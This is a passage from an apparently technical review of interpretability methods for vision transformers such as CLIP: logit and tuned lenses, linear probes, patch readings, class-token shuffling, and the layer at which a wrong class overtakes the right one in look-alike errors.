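It is less clear whether the tuned lens improves on the logit lens for CLIP's class token. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens only on language models, though they expected it to work elsewhere, and Joseph listed it as an open problem for vision transformers. *LatentLens* (2026) tried it on image patches inside language models that accept pictures. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points for one of four combinations of models and did worse for the other three. This result may not carry over to a class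 token, because the patches pass through a language model and are mapped to a vocabulary of words.

Barez and colleagues also describe a newer alternative, the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in a middle layer's vector would alter the last layer's vector and averages this effect over many inputs. The resulting matrix converts the middle layer's vector before the readout. The matrix is computed from the later layers, so it doesn't have to be trained to match the final answer. The method was developed for language models. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worked best between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth and gave noisy readings in the early layers.

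### Reading single patches

The readout can also be applied to patch tokens, since they have the same number of entries as the class token. Joseph applied a supervised model's readout to every patch and displayed each result as an emoji. For a photo of a cat sitting in a toilet, patches on the cat gave "cat" and patches on the toilet gave "toilet". The model had learned only to give one label per image, yet the readings formed a rough map of the objects. Some readings were odd, such as a bagel at the centre of a green apple. The readout has only 1,000 class names, so it assigns one of them to a yellow patch on a goldfinch even if the patch encodes "yellow" or "wing".

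Vilas and colleagues found that in the last layer of a supervised ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 61% of the patches, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. In the larger ViT-L/16, it ranked first for 73%.

These readings depend heavily on the rest of the image. When Vilas and colleagues stopped ViT-B/32's patches from attending to each other, the share fell from 61% to 0.12%. With attention intact, the right class came top for 72% of the patches on the object and 56% of those in the background. Some of the background readings must have come from information that spread from the object through attention. But when they removed the object's patches from the input, 39% of the background patches still gave the right class, so the readout also responds to typical surroundings. A grass patch that reads as "zebra" may have received information from a nearby zebra,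 or it may just look like savannah.

### "The Explainability Illusion"

In October 2026, Schaffer and colleagues showed that even the rough match between patch readings and objects fails in many models. They surveyed 25 supervised or self-supervised classifiers and about 40 contrastive models. For each photo, they averaged the correct class's score separately over the object patches and the background patches, and they counted the photos in which the object's average was higher. For most models they used the second-to-last layer, because training does not directly constrain the last layer's patch tokens.

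| Models | Photos in which the object scores higher than the background |
|---|---|
| 12 standard supervised vision transformers | 70.5–98.7% |
| Two trained with sharpness-aware minimisation | 6.4% and 14.4% |
| DeiT, in three sizes | 1.4%, 4.1% and 92.2% |
| DINOv2, self-supervised, with a label readout | 41.1–97.9% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, in three sizes | 2.0–4.3% |
| MetaCLIP, Meta's version | 1.5–4.6% |
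| OpenCLIP | 2.0–13.8% |
| SigLIP with an added class token | 22.5% |

Every contrastive model was inverted, meaning that the background scored higher in more than two-thirds of the photos. In CLIP, the inversion is absent in the early layers and grows stronger with depth. In OpenCLIP models of the same size, more data and longer training mostly strengthened the inversion. To test whether CLIP's loss causes it, Schaffer and colleagues trained a SigLIP model with a class token, and that model was also inverted.

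DeiT-S, the most inverted of the classifiers, still labelled 90.6% of the same photos correctly. An inverted model can classify well because the learned matrix in an attention head can reverse the direction of a patch token before it reaches the class token. If a patch on an elephant has a component of −2 along the "elephant" direction and the head multiplies it by −1, the patch adds +2 to the class token, before weighting by attention. The logit lens skips the head, so it gives the patch a low elephant score even though the patch supports the label.

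Schaffer and colleagues proved that, in a toy model with one attention block, training cannot rule out background patches scoring higher than the object's. They scaled the model's attention matrix by a number α and adjusted the other weights to compensate. For every positive α and every α of −1 or below, the model classifies optimally and produces exactly the same class scores. The object's patches score higher on average when α is positive, and the background's do when it is negative. The loss is the same in both cases, so minimising it does not determine which patches score higher. The proof does not explain why CLIP-style models end up inverted. In experiments with small transformers on artificial images, the contrast between object and background strongly influenced the outcome, but sometimes a different random start alone changed it.

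Schaffer and colleagues argue that there was never a reason to expect patch readings to match the objects, whereas earlier researchers who noticed the inversion in CLIP treated it as a defect to repair. For look-alike errors, this means that a high "Cardigan" score on the patches at a corgi's rear is no evidence that those patches push the label toward the Cardigan, and they might push it away. The study compared different locations for a single class, not two similar classes at the same location, so it is unknown whether the margin between two breeds is also inverted.

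A safer approach is to include the matrices through which a patch acts on the class token. The decomposition by Gandelsman and colleagues does this by scoring what each head writes from a patch into the class token. Another option, used for CLIP-B/32 by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *Interpreting and Controlling Vision Foundation Models via Text Explanations*, is to send a patch token through all the remaining layers without letting it exchange information with other tokens. In each attention block, the token passes only through the matrices that would normally process its content, and the MLP blocks work as usual. They then compare the resulting vector, which has the form of a last-layer output, with text embeddings.

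To test the readings, Chen and colleagues covered the object named in a reading and repeated the procedure. The name fell further in the ranking than when they covered random areas of the same total size, so the readings depend on the named objects. They did not check for inversion. The later layers were also never trained to run with attention switched off, and Chen and colleagues found that adding a little random noise after each layer improved their results when they used the readings to edit the model.

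### Pictures instead of class names

All these methods can only return names from a list. If a layer encodes the pose of a dog or the texture of its coat, a list of breeds won't reveal it. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) instead turned the states inside CLIP into pictures. The study used CLIP ViT-bigG/14, a large encoder with 48 layers, because the image generator Kandinsky 2.2 can generate pictures from its output.

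They began with the Diffusion Lens, an existing method that passes a middle layer's state through the final normalisation and then to an image generator. It works like the logit lens but uses a generator instead of class names. The pictures began to resemble the input only around layer 30, whereas earlier work on text encoders had obtained meaningful pictures from the first layer on. This may mean that CLIP assembles an image's content late, but the generator was trained only on final states, so the pictures have the same weakness as the logit lens.

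For single attention heads, the Diffusion Lens mostly produced similar pictures that had little to do with the input. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore developed the Diffusion Steering Lens. It runs the encoder on the real image and on random noise, and then exaggerates the difference that one head makes:

new output = output for noise + 100 × (output for the image − output for noise)

The encoder continues from this new output, but every later head and MLP block keeps the output it had for the noise. The picture therefore shows only the head's direct contribution.

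Takatsuki and colleagues switched off single heads and found that heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to affect the final embedding more, though some of these made little difference, perhaps because other heads compensated. They also pasted an object such as a flower onto photos and asked a vision-language model which heads' pictures showed it. Switching off those heads moved the embedding back toward that of the original photo. This worked better than switching off random heads, and almost as well as switching off heads chosen using the original photo's embedding.

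The pasted objects were easy to tell from the rest of the photo, and the picture examples came from only eight ImageNet images. Differences between similar classes are harder to judge this way. A generator has to fill in every part of a picture, and Takatsuki and colleagues warn that it can add details of its own. If the picture for a head shows a corgi with a long tail, the tail may come from the head or from the generator. The pictures also don't show the margin between two breeds, so they are more useful for choosing which heads to examine than for measuring how much a head contributed to an error.

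## What do trained probes find in each layer, and does the model use it?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations while leaving the model unchanged. Probes trained on class tokens are generally more accurate in later layers. But when a researcher swapped class tokens between photos in the early and middle layers of several vision transformers, the models still labelled most photos correctly. A layer can therefore contain information about an image's class that the model does not need for its answer.

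### Training a probe

To build a probe for layer 6, a researcher runs thousands of labelled photos through the image encoder and saves each photo's class token after that layer. The probe then computes a score for each class:

score of class c at layer l = w_{l,c} · z_l + b_{l,c}

As before, z_l is the class token, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and constant. Training adjusts them so that the softmax of the scores gives the correct labels a high probability. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new photos and repeats the procedure for the other layers. A probe can also take a single patch token or the average of all patch tokens as input.

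The logit lens applies the same final readout to every layer, but a probe learns new weights for each. In the earlier two-number example, layer 9 stored the evidence about the breed in the second number, and the logit lens read the first, but a probe would learn to read the second. Unlike the tuned lens, a probe is trained on the true labels, so a good one should return "Pembroke" even for a Pembroke corgi that the model misclassifies as a Cardigan.

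In an online lab note, *Early information in ViT CLS tokens is not used* (January 2026), lrast found that probes trained separately for each layer of a supervised ViT-B/16 were much more accurate than the model's final classifier applied to the same class tokens. At layer 5, the final classifier ranked the right class first for only about 10% of the images.

A probe can also be more accurate than a CLIP-style model's own readout at the end of the network. For the largest Perception Encoder, Bolya and colleagues report 85.4% ImageNet accuracy with text embeddings and 89.5% with a linear probe on the frozen features, so the probe makes about 28% fewer errors with the same image encoder. But some of this gain probably comes from learning ImageNet's labelling conventions, such as its odd use of "tiger cat".

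### What probe accuracy shows

A probe's high accuracy on new photos shows that the activations contain information correlated with the label, but not which information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions in the activations, and that the model may use none of them. For instance, Cardigan corgis come in some coat colours that Pembrokes rarely have, so a probe could separate many photos of the two breeds by coat colour even if the model's readout depended on ear shape.

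Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that information is missing. A photo's pixels contain all the information the network receives about it, yet a linear probe on raw pixels would distinguish corgi breeds poorly. Each layer computes its tokens from those of the previous layer, so the tokens taken together cannot gain information about the photo. When probe accuracy rises with depth, the network has either put the information into a form that a linear probe can read or moved it from the patch tokens to the token that the probe reads. When accuracy falls, the information may have been lost or changed into a form that the probe can't read.

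A probe's average accuracy also reveals little about how it performs on the photos that the model gets wrong. Suppose CLIP mislabels 100 of 1,000 corgi photos, and a probe on layer 9 also mislabels 100. If they are the same 100 photos, the probe corrects none of CLIP's errors. If the probe instead labels 75 of CLIP's 100 mislabeled photos correctly, where guessing between two breeds would get about 50 right, layer 9 contains evidence about the breed that did not decide CLIP's label.

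A second probe on the last layer can help show whether that evidence survives. If it also gets about 75 of the 100 photos right, the evidence is probably still there and the comparison with the text embeddings misses it. If it gets only 20 right, the class token has lost the evidence or stores it differently. Both interpretations depend on correct labels, because a probe that matches a wrong label has not corrected an error.

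### Is the last layer the most informative?

For ImageNet classes, CLIP's class token is most informative in the last layer. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ViT-B/16 models without training a probe. Each test photo was classified by a majority vote among the labels of the 20 training photos with the most similar class tokens. CLIP's accuracy peaked at 75.75% in layer 12, the last layer. It rose steeply over the last few layers, as did the supervised model's, while two self-supervised models, DINO and MoCo-v3, had useful class tokens earlier.

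*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) trained linear probes on every layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 and found that in the middle layers, the class token was worse for ImageNet classification than ordinary patch tokens. The class token overtook them only in the final layers. This fits an estimate by Bolya and colleagues, based on object detection, that their own ViT-L/14 uses about six layers to assemble its summary of the image.

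In CLIP, as in Perception Encoder, earlier layers do better than later ones on tasks that depend on location. When Walmer and colleagues used patch tokens to match points on one object, such as an animal, with the same points on another, CLIP did best at layer 8 of 12. They also grouped the patch tokens by similarity and compared the groups with labelled parts of objects. CLIP's groups matched the parts less well than those of the supervised model, DINO and MoCo-v3, but matched whole objects better than those of DINO and MoCo-v3. Two breeds may differ mainly in one part, such as the tail, so this weakness could contribute to errors between similar classes, but the test did not measure such errors.

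### Unfamiliar images

The last layer is less reliable when the images differ from those the model was trained on. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of one supervised vision transformer with 86 million parameters, using 11 image sets that included flowers, pets, sketches and small photos with added noise or blur. The late layers did well on flowers, which resemble the training data. The less a set resembled the training data, the more the late layers fell behind the middle ones. After the researchers trained the whole model further on each set, the last layers gave the best results again. They conclude that late layers specialise in the images and classes used in the original training.

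Odonnat and colleagues could not measure directly how far each set was from the training data, so they ordered the sets by the accuracy of the further-trained models. This meant a set could count as unfamiliar simply because it was hard. In a more controlled follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues trained probes on clean photos and tested them on photos of the same kind with increasing noise, blur or other damage. As the damage increased, the best layer came earlier. The classes stayed the same, so they cannot explain the shift.

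The follow-up covered 15 models and 18 sets of images, but no CLIP model. It also included values from inside the blocks, such as those in the middle of the MLP. The table shows its results for pet breeds and aircraft types, two sets whose classes often look alike. Each gain is the difference, in percentage points, between the best position in the network and the output of the last layer.

| Model (307 million parameters) | Pets, last layer | Gain | Aircraft, last layer | Gain |
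|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised vision transformer | 85.4% | +4.8 | 49.6% | +6.2 |
| DINOv2 | 91.4% | +1.4 | 70.3% | +6.5 |
| DINOv3 | 94.8% | 0.0 | 78.9% | +4.1 |
| AIMv2 | 95.1% | +0.6 | 74.1% | +3.8 |

Probing only the last layer's output thus understates how well these models' activations separate types of aircraft. The gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best position after seeing the test results. The gains also don't show that the last layers lose the information. For AIMv2, the best position for aircraft was inside the last layer's MLP. The middle of an MLP typically has four times as many numbers as the token it writes to, which gives a probe more features to use.

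The choice of token may matter as much as the layer. In the first study, which probed the class token, probes classified pets less accurately from the middle of the MLP than from the block's output (83.5% against 89.2%, each at its best layer). In the follow-up, which averaged the patch tokens of a larger supervised model, accuracy on the same pets was 4.5 points higher from the middle of the last MLP than from the block's output. A layer-by-layer curve therefore applies only to the token and the position in the block that were probed.

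### What happens to CLIP's patches in the late layers?

In CLIP itself, patches of different things become harder to tell apart near the end of the network. In *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025) used the cosine between two patches' tokens to predict whether the patches showed the same category. They tested every layer except the last, on 1,000 photos from each of four datasets. The predictions improved through the early layers, then got sharply worse over the last two layers tested in ViT-B/16 and the last seven in ViT-L/14.

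They also measured how well each patch matched the text embedding of its category. The match improved steeply at first but barely in CLIP's late layers, which also make patches much less distinct.

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a few abnormal patch tokens, which have very large values in a few entries. These tokens appear in the middle layers, and almost all other patches attend to them in the deeper layers. As the other patches take in the same content, they become more alike. The abnormal tokens are nearly identical across photos, with cosine similarities above 0.98, so much of that content is probably not specific to the photo.

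The measure may exaggerate the loss, because it compares the tokens directly instead of training a probe. For example, two patches with the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (10, 10) to both raises it to 0.995, but the difference between them stays the same, so a probe could still separate them. The categories in the test, such as people and cars, were also much easier to distinguish than breeds.

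A loss in the patches does not imply a loss in the class token, which becomes more informative in the same layers. Similar classes would be at risk if the patches lost a distinguishing detail before the class token collected it. For example, once the patches at a corgi's rear lose the detail about the tail, the late layers can no longer recover it from those patches.

### Do probes on different layers fail on the same images?

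In *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on eight layers of CLIP ViT-L/14 and compared their mistakes. They report that relatively few images were misclassified by several of the classifiers. The overlap was somewhat larger in ViT-B/16 but still low. Combining the layers improved detection.

These classifiers had to distinguish real photos from AI-made images, not name the object. AI-made images can contain small irregularities in texture, and classifiers on the middle layers generally detected these images better than those on the last layer. The best layer was 12 for images from one generator and 18 for those from another. When Park and colleagues cut up and rearranged the images, which destroys the objects but leaves the fine texture, performance dropped most for the classifiers on late layers.

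The low overlap may not extend to object classes. The layers differ in how much fine texture they retain, so a task that depends on texture should produce different mistakes at different depths. A comparable test for dog breeds would check whether a probe on layer 8 correctly labels the corgis that a probe on layer 12 gets wrong.

### Swapping class tokens between images

In a lab note, lrast tested on ImageNet whether five Base-size vision transformers use what probes can read from the class token. At one layer, lrast shuffled the class tokens within random batches of 128 images and let the network continue, so the patches from a corgi image might be paired with the class token from a kettle image. If the network needed the information in the class token at that layer, it should give the wrong label.

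In all five models, probes found gradually more information about the label in each successive layer. In the four models other than CLIP, shuffling the class tokens between images hardly affected the final accuracy unless it was done in the last layers. The patch tokens still belonged to the right image, so later attention blocks could restore the right information to the class token. lrast concludes that these networks never use the early information in the class token and instead mainly build patch tokens that strongly separate the classes.

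Three of the models used other tokens alongside or instead of the class token for their final answer. DINOv2 also used the average of the patches, and DeiT used an extra token trained to imitate another network. When lrast switched these off in a second run, shuffling in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, as expected.

For CLIP, the lrast result doesn't show when the zero-shot model begins to depend on its class token. The version tested ignored that token and passed the average of the patch tokens to a newly trained classifier, so shuffling the class tokens hardly mattered at any layer. Zero-shot CLIP classifies images from the class token, so shuffling the class tokens between photos after the last layer would give each photo the label predicted for another.

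For the other models, the test shows that the network can do without the early information, but not that it never uses it. A middle layer might normally build on the corgi evidence in the class token. After a shuffle, the network could use the copy of that evidence in the patches instead, and accuracy would stay the same.

The test is also insensitive to small effects. If a shuffle in layer 6 lowered the right class's score by half a point, most photos would keep their label because their margin is larger, but a corgi with a margin of 0.3 over the other breed would be misclassified. Random swaps also rarely pair two similar classes. A more relevant test for look-alike errors would be to swap the class tokens of a Pembroke and a Cardigan and measure the margin between the breeds.

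The late layers may also matter less in bigger models. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) compared the class token in the last layer of DINOv2 models with its earlier states. In the smaller models, the last layer changed the class token greatly by adding a lot from the patches. In very large models, it made only small corrections. Shuffling would then probably begin to hurt earlier.

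*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trained a substitute network to rebuild each layer's output from features of that layer and the ones before it. When the substitute rebuilt the final class token, several early layers contributed as much as the last layer or more. Like a probe's accuracy, these contribution scores show that early layers contain information that helps to predict the final state, but not that the original model would fail without it. The result therefore only appears to contradict the lab note.

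### Information the model uses but a probe barely detects

A model can also depend on activations from which a probe can decode little. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a supervised ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles in simple artificial pictures. Each picture contained one to ten objects, and the model learned to count them without error. They then compared linear probes with activation patching, in which they copied a token's state from one picture into the same layer of another and checked whether the count changed.

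| Token and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the token change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Class token, middle layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| Class token, final layers | Yes | Yes |
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |

The class token behaves as in the shuffling test. To test the object patches in the middle layers, Huang and Chang took a square that appeared in both a picture with two objects and a picture with one. When they copied the square's token from the first picture into the second, the model's answer changed from one to two. Since the square was the same in both pictures, the copied token must have contained information about the rest of the first picture.

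In the final layers, the network had spread the count to the patches, but too late to affect the answer. Patch information in the last layer's output cannot affect the answer because no attention block remains to carry it to the class token.

The contrast in the middle layers comes partly from how the two tests work. The probe had to identify the exact count from ten options, while the copying test only had to change the model's answer from one to two. If a patch encodes only "there is another object", the probe would do poorly on it, but copying it would still change the answer. Further trials with three and four objects support this explanation, since copying patches moved the answer toward the right count but often did not reach it. Similarly, a probe for 1,000 ImageNet classes could miss a signal that matters only for the choice between two breeds, so a probe trained on just those two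 breeds would be better for studying that choice.

The same mismatch can occur between directions within one vector. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts images. A probe used a vector from layer 8 to classify prompts as coming from a navigation task or a Boolean one. Its accuracy was 100% with the full vector and averaged 82.5% with a single random direction. The direction with by far the strongest effect on the model's output gave only 54.0%, close to guessing. Ranking directions by probe accuracy would have put the most important one near the bottom.

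### Do probe scores show which patches matter?

Vilas and colleagues tested this by removing patches from photos. They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer of a supervised ViT-B/32, with ten photos per class. They then ordered each photo's patches by how highly the probe ranked the correct class and removed them one at a time. If this order reflects what the model uses, accuracy should fall faster when the highest patches are removed first than when the lowest are.

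In some inner layers, the probes identified the right class more often than the model's own readout did. But the probes' scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered for the model's answer.

A ranking that took attention into account worked much better. Vilas and colleagues used the model's own readout to estimate how much the class token would move toward the right class if it attended more to a given patch. They ranked the patches by this estimate and removed the least important first. The model's accuracy held or improved with up to 60% of the patches removed.

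The second ranking uses a fixed readout instead of a trained probe, but it also measures an effect on the class token, which the first doesn't. The comparison therefore doesn't show that probes are worse than the logit lens at identifying important patches. The probes may also have been less accurate than they could have been, with only ten photos per class.

The same study found information about the right class that appeared too late for the model to use. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, 95.6% of the photos had at least one patch for which the logit lens ranked the right class first, but the model labelled only 81.7% of the photos correctly, so at least three-quarters of the mislabelled photos must have had such a patch. This doesn't mean the model had recognised the object in those photos, because each photo has dozens of patches, which can point to several different classes, and the count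 doesn't show how the model could have picked the right one.

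## At which layer does the wrong class overtake the right one?

Nobody appears to have published the layer at which the wrong class overtakes the right one for ordinary CLIP or SigLIP mistakes, such as confusing two dog breeds. The closest CLIP measurements use photos with a misleading word written on them, and the class named by the word abruptly becomes decodable in the second half of the network. In older convolutional networks, classifiers on earlier layers gave the right answer for up to about half of the photos that the full network got wrong. But that figure overstates how often a network recognises an object at an earlier layer and then misclassifies it at the output, because checking enough layers will turn up some right answers by chance.

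### Four routes to the same wrong label

In this example, a 12-layer model again labels four photos of Pembroke corgis as Cardigans. The table gives invented logit lens margins for each photo. A positive margin means Pembroke is ahead.

| Trajectory | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pembroke never leads | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| The Pembroke leads, then falls behind | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
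| The breeds stay nearly tied until the last layer | 0.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| The model settles only on "corgi" | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the Pembroke class never leads at any layer, the network may never have extracted the detail that separates the breeds. The dog's rear might be out of view, or the missing tail might be too small a detail for the patches to capture. The detail might also be present in the patch tokens but not reach the class token, which is the only one of these cases where a better last layer could help.

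If the Pembroke leads at layer 9 but loses by the final layer, this suggests that the late layers caused the error. They may have added misleading evidence, for example from a coat colour that is more common in Cardigans, or weakened the evidence for the Pembroke. This looks like the easiest error to repair, since the right class was already ahead. It is also the easiest to detect falsely, because the logit lens can show a false lead when it decodes a middle layer in the wrong coordinates.

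In the third photo, the wrong class overtakes the right one at the last layer. The cause may still lie earlier, if that layer's input represented the breed poorly.

In the fourth case, no layer clearly separates Pembroke from Cardigan. The model identifies the dog as a corgi with high confidence, but its final margin of −0.1 corresponds to a cosine difference of 0.001, or a probability of about 48% for Pembroke when only the two breeds are compared. Minor details such as the lawn or the wording of the text template could determine the label.

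The margin alone can't show that the model has identified a corgi, since the two breeds can also be tied when "teapot" scores highest. A researcher could add up the probabilities of the two breeds, or compare the image with the word "corgi". With CLIP, these two checks can disagree because each name has its own text embedding. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024) gives the example of a photo of a monitor, which CLIP correctly classified as "equipment" at the broad level but labelled "miniskirt" at the narrower one. On one test set with two levels of classes, CLIP got both levels right for only about half of the photos. These results cover only the model's final answers, so they don't show which level came first inside the network.

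### Defining the layer

The crossover layer is the first layer from which the margin stays negative to the end. The first photo in the table has no real crossover, because the Cardigan leads in every reading. The second crosses over at layer 10 or 11 and the third at layer 12. The fourth also crosses over at layer 10 or 11, but this means little because its margin stays near zero throughout.

Two related definitions consider all classes at once. The saturation layer, which *Looking Beyond The Top-1* takes from earlier work on language models, is the layer after which the top-ranked class no longer changes. The prediction depth, from *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), uses training images instead of the model's readout. It is the earliest layer from which the most common class among the 30 training images with the most similar activations always matches the network's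 final answer. Both definitions apply to wrong answers as well as right ones.

A study that reports only the layer at which the top class stops changing can miss an earlier crossover, where the wrong class overtakes the right one. For example, if the wrong class, "Cardigan", passes the right class, "Pembroke", at layer 8 but "red fox" outranks both until layer 11, the crossover comes at least three layers before the prediction becomes final.

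If the logit lens has a built-in bias toward the Cardigan class in the early layers, Cardigan will lead there for every Pembroke photo, including those the model later labels correctly. Subtracting the average margin between the two classes over unrelated photos at each layer removes this bias.

*Looking Beyond The Top-1* found that the final ranking in a supervised ViT-L/16 tends to settle from the top down, starting with the winning class, then the second-placed class, and so on. This order could mislead someone studying confusions. In many look-alike errors, the right class presumably finishes second, so we would expect it to settle after the wrong class has won, whatever caused the error. An untrained language model showed a weaker version of the same order, so part of the pattern comes from the architecture rather than from training. Any crossover measurement is therefore worth repeating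 on an untrained network.

### Errors in supervised vision transformers

In the supervised models that Vilas and colleagues studied, the right class's average rank improves from block to block, for both the class token and the patches. But confusions between similar classes barely change this average, so we can't tell from it how often the wrong class overtakes the right one.

Their count of patches is more relevant to errors. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, as described earlier, at least three-quarters of the misclassified photos had a patch whose top class was the right one. The equivalent lower limits for five other variants range from 67% to 91% of errors. But patch readings from the last layer cannot affect the label, and a model with 196 patches has 196 chances to rank the right class first. The result doesn't show whether the class token ever favoured the right class in these photos.

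Vilas and colleagues came closer to the cause by comparing how MLP blocks process correctly classified and misclassified photos. Each of the many hidden units in an MLP block responds to some pattern in a token and adds a fixed vector to that token, scaled by the strength of the response. Applying the model's readout to this vector shows which classes the unit promotes. For every token, they took the five most active units and checked whether at least one of them had the right class among the five classes it promoted most.

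In the second-to-last MLP block, this was true of significantly more tokens in correctly classified photos than in misclassified ones. The only exception was a model that averages the patch tokens instead of using a class token. Most of the models also showed a smaller difference in their late attention blocks. Since MLP blocks raise the right class's score mainly near the end of the network, many errors may involve late blocks that raised that score too little or raised the scores of other classes instead. The comparison doesn't show whether this caused the errors. If earlier layers had already failed to detect the animal's distinguishing features, the units for the right class would have had little to respond to.

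The measure is also lenient when the model confuses similar classes, because a single unit often promotes several of them. One unit in ViT-B/32 promotes wolf spiders, garden spiders, barn spiders, harvestmen and spider webs. Another promotes the arctic fox, two kinds of bear, the wombat and the wild boar. If the model labels a barn spider a garden spider, the spider unit still counts as promoting the right class, even though it also promotes the wrong one and may barely change the margin between them. For similar classes, a better test would be to count how often these units promote the right class more than the wrong one.

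One photo in the study shows an impala that ViT-B/32 labelled an ibex, another horned, hoofed animal. Vilas and colleagues can use their attention-based method to rank patches separately for "impala" and "ibex" in any block and head, which can reveal parts of the animal that support one name more than the other. But the example doesn't include class scores by layer, so it doesn't show whether "impala" ever scored higher than "ibex".

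*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* used the logit lens on the class token of a supervised ViT-B/16 to measure the layer at which the right class first leads. The "adversarial" images were photos the researchers had blurred or added noise to, although the term usually refers to changes designed to fool a model. For each type and strength of damage, they trained the model further on 10,000 damaged photos and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

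Training on blurred photos raised accuracy on new blurred photos from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. After this training, the right class also took the lead at an earlier layer on average. Training on noisy photos produced a similar but smaller shift. Training on one kind of damage did not help with the other, and accuracy on undamaged photos hardly changed.

The average leaves out photos in which the right class never leads. Since the trained models get more photos right, the averages before and after training probably cover different photos. The study also records only the first layer at which the right class leads, even if that class later loses the lead. The average could therefore fall because the models recognize the right class earlier or because the wrong class overtakes it more often, although the higher accuracy makes earlier recognition more likely.

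Many of these errors were near misses. Before the extra training, the right class was among the model's top ten for 90.3% of the blurred photos, so it ranked between second and tenth in about 72% of the errors. The strongest blur training raised the share of photos with the right class in first place by 10.4 percentage points, but the share with it in the top ten by only 5.1 points. About half of the net gain in first-place classifications must therefore have come from moving the right class up from elsewhere in the top ten.

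### How often does a network lose the right answer?

The most detailed counts come from convolutional networks. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small classifiers at different depths to networks that they had already trained. They trained only the new classifiers, so the networks' own answers stayed the same. In VGG-16, a network that reached 59% accuracy on small photos from 200 classes, the predictions took these courses:

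| Internal classifiers | Final answer | Share of all photos |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right | Right | 55% |
| None right | Right | 4% |
| At least one right | Wrong | 16% |
| None right | Wrong | 25% |

The right answer had appeared at an earlier depth in about 39% of the network's errors (16 of 41 percentage points). Across four networks and three image datasets, this share reached about 50%. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of "overthinking".

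Given the 16%, VGG-16 could reach 75% accuracy, but only if one knew which of the seven answers to trust for each photo. The best single internal classifier, the sixth, had an accuracy of 59.3%, against 58.6% for the full network. When Kaya and colleagues stopped at the first sufficiently confident answer, VGG-16 reached at most 60.4%.

Much of the gap between 59.3% and 75% could arise because classifiers at different depths make different mistakes. Park and colleagues found little overlap between the mistakes of classifiers on different CLIP layers, though their task was to detect AI-made images. When errors overlap so little, almost every photo will be classified correctly at one layer or another, even if later layers never discard information that identifies the object.

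For a margin between two classes, the problem is worse. Suppose that the sign of the margin in the first 11 layers of a 12-layer model were pure chance, like 11 coin tosses. The right class would lead at least once in

1 − (1/2)^11 = 99.95% of the photos

Neighbouring layers in a real model resemble each other, so the true figure for meaningless readings would be lower, but it could still be high. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports an extreme case from a chat model that answers questions about images. Whenever the model answered wrongly on a yes-or-no test, the right answer had appeared in its middle layers, which the paper attributes to the model's strong tendency to answer "yes".

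Choosing the layer in advance avoids this inflation. A researcher could pick the best layer using half of the photos and count lost answers at that layer in the other half. Another check is to track a third breed, such as the Shiba Inu. If it also leads the Cardigan at some layer in most of the misclassified Pembroke photos, then a temporary lead for the Pembroke is not evidence of recognition.

The later layers also correct errors, and skipping them would make VGG-16 much less accurate. Its first internal classifier was right on about 24% of the photos, while its final answer was right on 59%. The layers after that classifier corrected a wrong answer on 38% of all photos and overturned a right one on 3%.

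Correctly classified photos serve as a control, because they show how often the leading class changes after a given layer even when the final label is right. Suppose that the Pembroke leads at layer 6 in 40% of the Pembroke photos that end up labeled "Cardigan", and that the Cardigan leads at layer 6 in 40% of those that end up labeled correctly. Layer 6 would then just be poor at telling the breeds apart, and the errors would not point to a special failure of the late layers. In chat models, *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) found abrupt late changes of prediction at similar depths in right and wrong answers, so a late change is not in itself a sign of an error.

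Kaya and colleagues found a difference between right and wrong answers in VGG-16. They measured how far the class probabilities at each internal classifier were from the final ones and added up the distances. On a scale standardised to the training photos, the total averaged −0.29 for right answers and 0.71 for wrong ones. Only 5.5% of the wrong answers had a lower total than the average right answer. Predictions thus tend to change more across the layers when the final label is wrong. This doesn't imply that the right class was ever ahead, because the total is also high when the prediction shifts between three wrong classes.

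As examples of lost answers, Kaya and colleagues picked 46 photos that only the first internal classifier got right. They suspect that it recognised the most prominent object from its overall shape, while later layers responded to irrelevant details. In one photo, the first classifier relied on a banana's general shape, but the banana's exposed top seems to have led the network to choose "ice cream". Even if this is the usual cause, it may not apply to similar breeds, because they have the same overall shape and the network needs fine details to tell them apart.

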